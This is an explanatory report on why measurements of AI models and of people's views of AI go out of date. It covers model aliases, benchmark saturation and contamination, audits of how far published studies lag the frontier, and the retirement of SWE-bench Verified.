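# How quickly measurements of AI capabilities and preferences go out of date, and how to track change over repeated studies

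## What an AI measurement is tied to, and how it goes out of date

Researchers mainly measure artificial intelligence by scoring a system's performance on tasks or by asking people what the system is good for and what they want from it. Much of this work consists of snapshot studies, which measure AI systems or people only once. But companies replace the systems within months, and people's habits change with them, so the findings go out of date, sometimes before anyone has read them.

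Suppose that in the spring of 2025 a research group gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, a hundred office tasks, and graders accept its work on forty. The group also asks five hundred workers whether they would like AI to take over each task, and for about half of the tasks the average answer leans towards yes. In November 2026 someone cites the study as evidence that AI can do 40 percent of office work and that workers want half of it automated. The group's results are as sound as they were in 2025, but the citation presents a result about GPT-4o as a result about AI in general, and workers' answers from 2025 as a lasting preference. The survey in this example resembles a real one. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025 and found them in favour of automation for 46.1 percent of tasks. It also had 52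 AI experts rate what the systems of the day could do.

### What a result depends on

Any such result depends on the system, the instrument, the people and the setting.

The system being measured includes a particular version of a model, since companies issue several under one name, and a harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which a tester reaches the model. Outsiders see little of this in commercial products. A company may add hidden instructions to every question, filter the answers, attach a web search or send some questions to a different model. An outsider who gets a good or bad answer therefore cannot tell which component produced it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem.

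The effect of test setup on scores was unusually visible with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its safeguards flagged a prompt, testers who used the programming interface got a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, each evaluator had to choose whether to score the refusal as a failure or have the harness retry the prompt on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, recorded this fallback on 9 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its Fable 5 score on that test therefore reflects, in small part, the performance of Opus 4.8. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have measured something different under the same name.

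The instrument is the set of tasks or questions and the rule for scoring them. A benchmark is an instrument with fixed tasks, used to compare models. A survey's instrument is its wording, answer scale and cutoff. Shao and colleagues counted workers as favourable to automating a task when its average rating exceeded 3 on a five-point scale. Only 7.11 percent of tasks reached 4. Either cutoff is defensible, but a later survey that used 4 would appear to show a sharp drop in support even if nobody had changed their mind.

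People take part in a study as users of the system, judges of its work or respondents, and their earlier experience with AI can affect the results. A grader who has read many machine-written reports probably marks the next one differently from a grader who has read none. Likewise, the experts in the survey above rated AI capability based on what they had seen by early 2025.

The setting covers prices, habits and the available alternatives. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November 2026, priced 20 percent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at exactly Fable's price, $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, according to the vendor price list in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A study that week of which flagship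 model firms considered the best value would have reflected a price gap that closed before the researchers could write it up.

### How results go out of date

The most familiar way a measurement goes out of date is that newer systems overtake the one in the study. The frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date, moves away from any fixed result. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of long coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3 percent and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported. The 56.3 percent score still holds for Fable 5.1, but since 9 November it has not described the newest Fable model. The gap is larger for GPT-4o, the model in the imagined study. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, compares its 33.2 percent on SWE-bench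 Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with 74.9 percent for GPT-5, and warns that the testing arrangements differed as well as the models.

A result can also go out of date because the system behind a name changes. An alias is a product or model name whose underlying model the company can replace without changing the name. A frozen model is a version that does not change, such as a dated release or a set of published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run). *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the example of gpt-4o, an alias, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a frozen version. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. If a study reports testing deepseek-chat without giving a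 date, readers cannot tell which release was tested.

Sometimes a change of model does not show in the headline score. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) had Google's Gemini classify twelve mathematics tasks on 30 October 2025 and again seven weeks later, by which time Google had moved the product from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini got seven of the twelve right both times, but its answers on individual tasks changed. Twelve tasks are very few, and chatbots' answers vary somewhat from run to run anyway, so the study is better evidence that a stable average can hide changes in individual answers than of how large those changes were.

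Researchers can guard against this by naming a dated version, but many do not. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of how clinical language models handle drug resistance, collected its data in September and October 2026 through undated aliases, and the researchers acknowledge that they can no longer tell which versions answered. Dated names are only a partial safeguard. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering was the one in the company's own safety evaluation. Companies also retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues note that the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 tested in a well-known study of drifting performance are gone, so nobody can repeat the work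 on them. They prefer models with published weights, which researchers can store.

A chatbot's behaviour can change within weeks. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a project that asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated an abortion bill, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion prompts rose, then returned to its earlier level a week later. Metaxa and Engler call their results preliminary and do not claim to know the cause. Researchers who tested GPT-5 only during that week would have reported a temporary refusal rate as its usual one.

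The benchmark itself can stop measuring well. Many factual benchmarks contain questions whose correct answers change with events, but their answer keys stay fixed. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24 to 64 percent of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, had outdated answers by July 2025. A model that gives the current correct answer to such a question loses the point, and newer models lose more points this way because they know more recent facts. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models, or contaminated, meaning its questions have appeared in training data.

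An answer key becomes somewhat less useful as its material ages, even if it has no errors. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used twelve sets of dated questions and texts and found that the older an evaluation was, the worse it predicted a model's later performance.

Finally, a measurement can go out of date because the people surveyed change, or their standards do. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, a software developer's account of his own year, Willison (2026) recalls that before November 2025 he did not use Anthropic's coding assistant daily because he had to correct it too often. After Claude Opus 4.5 arrived, the default result was generally right. He spent December experimenting and by January was ready to use such tools for real work. He is only one enthusiastic developer, but a survey that reached him in October and again in January would have recorded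 two honest and quite different opinions of coding assistants.

### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The index lists 75 models released between 1 September 2025 and 13 August 2026, or one every four to five days. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. Fourteen points is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024. GPT-4o scores about 34 points below Claude Fable 5.

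Models also stay at the top for less time than they used to. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon displaced Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October 2026, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), and Fable 5.2 passed Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Researchers who set out in mid-October to test "the best available model" would have had to switch models twice within a month or so.

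Scores on individual tests can change much faster than an index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent as recently as early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and that Fable 5 reached 88 percent. The 88 percent score comes from a second version of the problem set. If the older score comes from the first version, some of the difference is due to the change in problems, although it is hard to believe that most of it is.

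### Out of date and wrong

A result is wrong if it misdescribes its own period, for example because the answer key had errors or the sample left out most of the workforce. It is out of date if it described its period correctly but a reader applies it to another. A wrong result needs correction, while an old one needs only its date. The ageing answer keys can lead to both problems. A score from the year of the benchmark's release, when the key was right, is only old, but a score computed with the same key in July 2025 was already wrong when it came out.

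Iacono audited 40 publications and found that many were about models already superseded on the day of publication. He distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after the systems have changed. For example, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true because it describes a dated observation, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is about a changing population, so the same experiment may support it one month and not the next.

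Claims also age at different speeds. In Iacono's proposed scheme, scores, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something are the most likely to go out of date when a new model is released. Refusals, speed and cost change whenever the company alters the product. Patterns of error may persist after scores change, and findings about trust, learning or the organisation of work often last longer, though people were still reacting partly to the model. Iacono has not tested the scheme, and it should not be read as a table of expiry dates.

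The scheme does fit the imagined study. Suppose that GPT-4o failed mostly on tasks where the worker knew something that nobody had written down, such as which client dislikes phone calls. A far stronger model would lack that information too, so the explanation could still hold when the 40 percent figure no longer does. Giving a new model a few dozen of the tasks GPT-4o failed would be a good way to check.

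### Measuring again

Suppose the group returns in November 2026. Each round of data collection is called a wave. If the group asks a new sample of five hundred workers the same questions, the study is a repeated cross-section, which shows how opinion in the workforce has changed. If it surveys the original five hundred again, they form a panel, which also shows which individuals changed their minds.

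For the office tasks, the group needs an anchor, meaning a task, answer or model that it keeps identical across waves so that the waves can be compared. Without one, it can't tell whether a lower score comes from stricter graders or a weaker model. The obvious choice is the version of GPT-4o from the first wave, provided that the group recorded which one it was and OpenAI still offers it. Suppose the new graders accept 33 of its hundred answers, where the old ones accepted 40. If the model, the harness and the tasks are the same, and the drop isn't due to chance, then the graders have probably become stricter, and a new model that scores 80 would have scored higher with the old graders.

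Two polls on the same topic don't reliably measure change if they ask different questions of different populations. Metaxa and Engler cite figures showing that 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, and that 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally in March 2026. Use has very likely grown, but the 33-point difference doesn't measure that growth, because the country, question and time frame all differ.

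A series break is a jump in a series of measurements caused by a change of method rather than a change in the thing measured. Until November 2026, the website Globaia charted the best model's score since 2023 on the Artificial Analysis index. Version 5 of the index then re-scored only the newest models, which left the old models without scores on the new version, so Globaia moved the whole chart to the ECI. If it had added the version 5 scores to the end of the old line, part of any rise or fall that month would have come from the new test.

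## Audits of published studies: how old the tested models are

Studies like the one imagined in the previous section, which tests GPT-4o and is later used as evidence about AI in general, are common. Three audits from 2026 examined how old the models in published research were. One measured the models' distance from the frontier in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other two measured their age, one in quarters and one in days, so the headline figures can't be compared directly.

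### The gap to the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conducted the largest audit, *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. About a third of these were in medicine.

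For each paper, the audit compared the ECI score of the highest-scoring model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. This method favors the papers, since a study that tested one strong model and five weak ones is judged only by the strong one. Even so, the median gap across the 12,668 papers with usable scores was 10.45 points.

Epoch AI currently finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so a gap of 10.45 points equals about nine months of progress (10.45 ÷ 14 × 12). This conversion is not a result of the audit, and it depends heavily on the period. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, and at that rate the same gap would equal nearly sixteen months. The audited papers come from both periods, so nine months is best read as the time the frontier would need to rise 10.45 points at its current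 rate.

The gap also widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an Epoch AI estimate that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. Subtracting the first figure from the second suggests that the models in published papers improved by about 8 points a year, so researchers adopt better models about two-thirds as fast as companies release them. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was still most often GPT-4o, almost two years after its release.

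### What the missing dates do to the estimate

The auditors needed test dates to calculate the gap, but researchers seldom report them. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text yielded a usable answer, only 877 (18.4 percent) included a date. For the others, including all the papers for which they had only an abstract, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays and analyzed the papers with a stated date separately.

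| Assumed date of testing | Papers | Median gap (ECI points) | Months at 14 points a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 | 12.7 |
| 180 days before publication | 12,668 | 10.45 | 9.0 |
| 365 days before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 | 3.3 |
| Date stated in the paper | 746 | 3.52 | 3.0 |

The first three rows cover nearly the same papers. Moving the assumed test date back makes the gap smaller because the best model available on the earlier date was weaker. The top row is still useful because it comes close to the gap a reader faces on the day a paper appears, about a year.

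The figure of 10.45 is probably too high for the gap at the time of testing. The 180-day default approximates the usual delay between submission and publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit, so for journal articles the delay from testing to publication should be longer. The papers that state a date also suggest a smaller gap, but they are an unusual group. Only 5 percent of full texts in coding and 28 percent in medicine included a date, and researchers who record one may also choose their models more carefully. For the typical paper, a gap of three to nine months seems a fair estimate.

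Another problem is that many researchers report testing "ChatGPT", which is an alias, without giving a version. The audit counts such papers as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. By this rule, the best model in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 was GPT-3.5 or older, but the researchers explicitly named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 in only 207 of them. Most of the others just wrote "ChatGPT", which in late 2025 ran a far stronger model than GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned the model by the paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. The change is small, but the original rule may also exaggerate the trend, because it treats a 2026 paper as a test of a 2023 model.

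The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The gap was positive and growing under every assumed delay, and on two other capability scales, one of them built from people's votes between pairs of answers. The growth is more informative than the gap itself because, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, a positive gap is close to inevitable, since researchers can hardly test a model better than the best one available.

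### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into temporal lag, tier lag and underspecified configuration. Temporal lag occurs when a company releases a better model between the tested model's release and the day of the test. Companies usually sell a strong and a cheap model of the same generation, and tier lag occurs when researchers test the cheap one, for instance GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Configuration is underspecified when researchers don't report settings that affect the result, such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools.

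To measure tier lag, the audit compared each tested model with a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it and available by the time of the test. Such a model existed for 4,014 papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points. This median is sensitive to the choice of release date and index. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero. Testing a cheap model is reasonable for a clinic that intends to buy it, so tier lag matters mainly when researchers draw conclusions about what AI can do.

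The evidence on settings is stronger because it requires no assumption about dates. Among 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether it was on. Disclosure was lower for tool use, at 5.6 percent of the papers where it applied. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting relevant to their model. The highest rate for any year was 3 percent, in 2026.

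Omitted settings can change scores a great deal, though the audit doesn't measure how much. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example from SWE-bench Verified in which nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent. Six of the nine steps are estimates from nearby experiments, and the three measured steps also involve a switch to an older model. The example makes it plausible that the effects of different settings compound, but the eightfold drop is not itself a finding.

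### Why the lag grows even if nobody changes anything

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in calendar time rather than capability. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and used software to search the titles and abstracts for model names. The software found a model family with a known release date in 5,775 records. The lag is the number of quarters between the newest release in that family and the paper's publication. For example, a paper published in the second quarter of 2025 about a family last updated in the fourth quarter of 2023 has a lag of six quarters.

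The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that rise would have occurred even if researchers had carried on as before, because once a company stops updating a model family, the lag of new papers about it grows by one quarter every quarter. The rise therefore shouldn't be judged against a baseline of zero growth.

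To estimate how the lag would have grown if researchers had not moved to newer models, Bin Tareaf and colleagues held the mix of model families at its 2023 proportions and let only the lag within each family change. In this counterfactual, the mean lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter, or about nine months a year, and reaches 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It grows by less than one quarter per quarter because some of the families were still receiving updates. The observed lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, or about four months a year. Researchers who moved to newer models therefore offset 56 percent of the drift (1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753), with a confidence interval of 50 to 65 percent.

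The lag was much longer in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without a system and are usually considered the strongest medical evidence. The median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). After adjustment for publication date, the lag in trials was 4.62 quarters longer than in other empirical studies when comparing medians, and 1.57 quarters longer when comparing means. The difference in means was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

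Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62 percent of the randomised trials that named a model had tested a discontinued family, meaning one without a release since the start of 2024, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials lagged no further behind than other studies. The team attributes the gap to the models trial researchers choose, not to how long trials take.

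The data don't really support that conclusion. Only 22 trials concerned a current family, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge is too few to rule out an effect of duration. The measure also hides delay in this group because it assigns each study the newest release in the family at the time of publication. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and came out two years later is therefore counted as testing a version its participants never used. The audit also treats ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as one discontinued family, so a trial that began in 2023 with the ChatGPT of the day and took three years would look like a poor choice of model, when the real cause was its duration. Model choice and trial duration probably both contribute to the age of the tested models, and this design can't separate their effects.

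### Forty records and no decay rate

Iacono chose a smaller sample that he could document record by record. He picked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, aiming for variety of subject and publication route, so the sample is purposive, not random. He found candidates with ChatGPT's help, without a fixed search string, and coded all the studies himself. His results therefore can't be generalized to the wider literature.

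In this sample, the newest model in a study was a median of 281 days old when the study was published, with a range of 11 to 939 days. The median is about nine months, as in the capability audit, but the match is a coincidence. Iacono counts the days from a model's release to the paper's publication, whereas Gringras and Salahshoor estimate how far a model trailed its best rival when it was tested.

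Median model age was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. This difference shows publication lag, the delay between a test and its publication. Cheung and Zhang collected answers from GPT-4o on 25 October 2024, but their journal article came out in February 2026, more than fifteen months later. They revised it until November 2025 without running the model again. Peer review does not explain every case, since three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

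Despite its title, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* does not estimate a half-life. Doing so would require knowing what share of conclusions stop holding after a given time, and Iacono recorded the ages of models without checking whether any conclusion still held. He also doubts that a single rate exists, because over the same number of days a new model may barely improve on a task that older models already do well but go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a coding task. The companies' before-and-after scores that he cites, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, can't settle the question, because the testing arrangements changed along with the models.

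This is why Iacono's scheme from the previous section sorts claims rather than whole papers. He would have the researchers classify and date each central claim, and focus on updating those that depend on the tested models being close to the frontier.

### From one model to "AI"

Results from an old model do little harm if readers know which model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also examined whether abstracts drew conclusions about the tested model or about AI or language models in general. They estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts made the general claim (confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9 percent). The odds of such a claim rose by 23 percent with each year of publication.

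DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned these labels, and the estimate is corrected for its errors. Two people coded a sample by hand. Compared with their 231 agreed or adjudicated labels, DeepSeek appeared to miss about a quarter of the general claims, so the corrected share is higher than the raw one. The share would be 50.2 percent with only one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6 percent with only the other's, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The share also rose in the hand-coded papers, from 42 percent in 2022 to 2024 to 60 percent in 2025 and 2026.

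Half of all abstracts make general claims, but some of these claims may be justified, because the coding treats a general conclusion from ten leading models and one from a single outdated chatbot alike. A narrower measure counts papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, used a minimal setup or didn't disclose it, and made a general claim without comparing the model's performance with that of humans. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9 percent) met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8 percent if either a general claim or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the third. The stricter figure is the better guide to how often an abstract seriously misleads, although readers often can't identify the misleading ones from the abstract alone.

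### Reporting checklists for version and date

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that covers the exact model identifier, means of access, testing dates, reasoning mode, tools, prompts and number of runs. They treat three items as the minimum for most papers: the exact model version, whether the paper is about the frontier or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these three would take about two sentences in a methods section, and they want journals to reject papers that omit any of them without sending those papers to review.

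Oddly, the minimum omits the date of testing, even though missing dates make the audit's own headline so uncertain. The separate VERSIO-AI specification instead makes a missing model version or date the grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule is better, because an exact identifier shows which system was tested, but readers also need the date to work out which other systems were available.

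In medicine, a reporting checklist alone may not be enough. CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI, has included the algorithm version since 2020. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version, access date or similar detail in only half of the randomised trials that named a model, and in 83 percent of studies that compared models with each other. Their software searched only titles and abstracts, and trial researchers may well give the version in the methods section, so the result doesn't support their inference that nobody can tell which model version half of the randomised evidence refers to. In an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, Ko and colleagues found a model version in 96.9 percent of papers and the date of the queries in 50.9 percent, so the date seems to be the detail that researchers leave out.

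Iacono also proposes steps for the months after the experiment. When a journal accepts a paper, the researchers would add a short note listing newer models and the conclusions these might affect. For a claim that is important and likely to change, they would test a newer model on a small set of cases chosen in advance, such as those near a pass mark, and publish the result as a dated supplement that leaves the original analysis intact. Iacono ran into a limit of these rules when he applied them to his own paper. He had used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT, which did not show him the exact version, so he could report only the product label.

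### Whether newer models would change the conclusions

The main objection to all these audits is that findings from an old model can still hold for newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point themselves: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." For example, a study may find that chatbots give worse advice when patients describe their symptoms vaguely, and a stronger model might have the same weakness. Many people also use cheap or old models, so a result about GPT-4o mini may apply to them better than a result about a frontier model.

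If old models were making researchers too pessimistic, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit found a difference of −0.29 points, slightly in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval of −0.79 to 0.20, which includes zero. This is limited evidence against the idea that outdated models account for most of the negative conclusions about AI in the literature. Papers with negative conclusions may also have set harder tasks, and the software's labels for positive and negative conclusions fell slightly short of the auditors' target for agreement with human coders.

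Repeating old evaluations on newer models is the most direct way to see whether their results still hold, but the audits contain few examples. Of Iacono's 40 records, three clearly updated their evidence with a newer model. Kliem and colleagues first tested ChatGPT's adherence to treatment guidelines for prolonged epileptic seizures with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, with different numbers of repetitions. Patel and colleagues tested a series of dated GPT versions on medical cases and exam questions. The developers of DevBench, a coding benchmark, updated the models they tested for the third version of their paper but also changed how they built the benchmark. In a fourth record, Xiao and Wang used GPT-4o in July 2025 to check their study of how well chatbots predict people's social decisions, about two years after their first runs.

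Iacono coded whether researchers had added a newer model but did not count how often their conclusions changed, so these four cases can't establish a rate. In two of the three refreshes, changes to the repetitions or the benchmark could also have affected the results. Estimating a rate would require rerunning a sample of published evaluations on a current model, with the original tasks and scoring, and counting the reversals. Gringras and Salahshoor leave that to future work, but they plan to repeat their own audit with the same protocol in the second quarter of 2028, which would show whether the gap is still widening.

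## Running the same test on newer models

The simplest way to find out whether an old result still holds is to give a newer model the same tasks and score its answers by the same rule. If only the model has changed, any difference in scores comes from how the two models perform on those tasks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how, in 2012, a neural network easily beat the competing programs on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the current period of deep learning. The comparison was easy to accept because every program had classified the same images.

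The design works only if the models have not seen the tasks or their solutions in training, the scoring rule accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and the harness is comparable from one model to the next. The old model's score must also leave room for improvement, because a test on which it already scored 97 percent can hardly register any. When one of these conditions fails, scores can rise or stall for reasons that have little to do with the models, and readers cannot tell this from the scores alone.

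### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found that 29 had largely stopped separating the best models. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top scores are too close together to rank the models reliably and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

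To measure this, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a public leaderboard by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce on a test of that length. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error and close to 0 when the gap is large. They treat 0.7 and above as high saturation, and 14 of the 29 benchmarks reached 0.9.

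The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice, though. The standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions grows, but Akhtar and colleagues calculated it from the square root of that number, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. If the best model scores 80 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 75, their formula gives an index of 0.85, which is high saturation. Counting all 500 questions gives an index of 0.03, which means the test still separates the two models fairly well. When they tried the full count, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Counting every question can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is probably too high, and the ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than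 the count.

The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so a test on which five models all score 30 percent looks as saturated as one on which they all score 97 percent. Some of the 29 tests may therefore become useful again if newer models score higher on them.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those released in the previous two years, 42.9 percent had high saturation, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together. The other was the number of questions, but that is partly because the saturation formula includes the length of the test. The figure for recent benchmarks seems more important than the trend.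 If it is even roughly right, a researcher who picks a recent benchmark for a study of several years has a fair chance of picking one that is already highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with hidden questions to last longer, because models can't memorise unpublished questions. They found no difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This evidence is also a little weak, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the team could not fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

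There is still good reason to expect this pattern. In the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question's power to separate AI models is the product of how close its difficulty is to the ability of the best models and how little of it has leaked. Secrecy protects only against leaks, so a secret question that every leading model can answer is useless for ranking them. An expert, however, can write a question hard enough that some of them fail. This is a theoretical argument, not an estimate from benchmark scores. It implies that as models improve, useful questions have to be harder, and fewer people are able to write them.

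### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to retirement

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Its fix must pass hidden tests taken from the original fix, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

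The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers checked 1,699 of them, with three developers to a task. OpenAI discarded the 68.3 percent in which any of the three found a serious fault, and 500 of the rest became the new benchmark. The same GPT-4o model, in the same harness, scored 16 percent on the old set and 33.2 percent on the new one. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI also warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

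Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and staff wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. They took the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

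The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4 percent as the share of the whole benchmark, but the figure applies only to the audited tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500. Even this smaller share lowers the practical ceiling to 83.6 percent, the score of a model that solved every other task and none of these 82. The best model, at 80.9 percent, was therefore less than three points from the ceiling, rather than the 19 points it would be from a ceiling of 100.

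The engineers audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject correct work but unlikely to find tests that accept faulty work, which would mostly be among the tasks that models pass. The whole set therefore probably contains more than 82 bad tasks.

### Contamination

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A model that remembers the solution has an advantage on a fair task, but when the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't state, memory may be the only way to pass. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software the task involved,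 and the model added it.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. The rise wasn't necessarily due to memorization, since earlier models may have memorized the same solutions. But a six-point difference between two models on this test could easily come from differences in their training data.

In a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach as it went, to see whether they could recite details they should not have known. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original repair word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced parts of the description and the repair. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published examples but did not count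 the tasks affected. The examples are convincing evidence that models from three companies had seen parts of the benchmark, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might also have a strategic reason to retire the test, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals' models look better than they are. This caution is fair, but the evidence includes OpenAI's own model, and anyone can look up the faulty tests.

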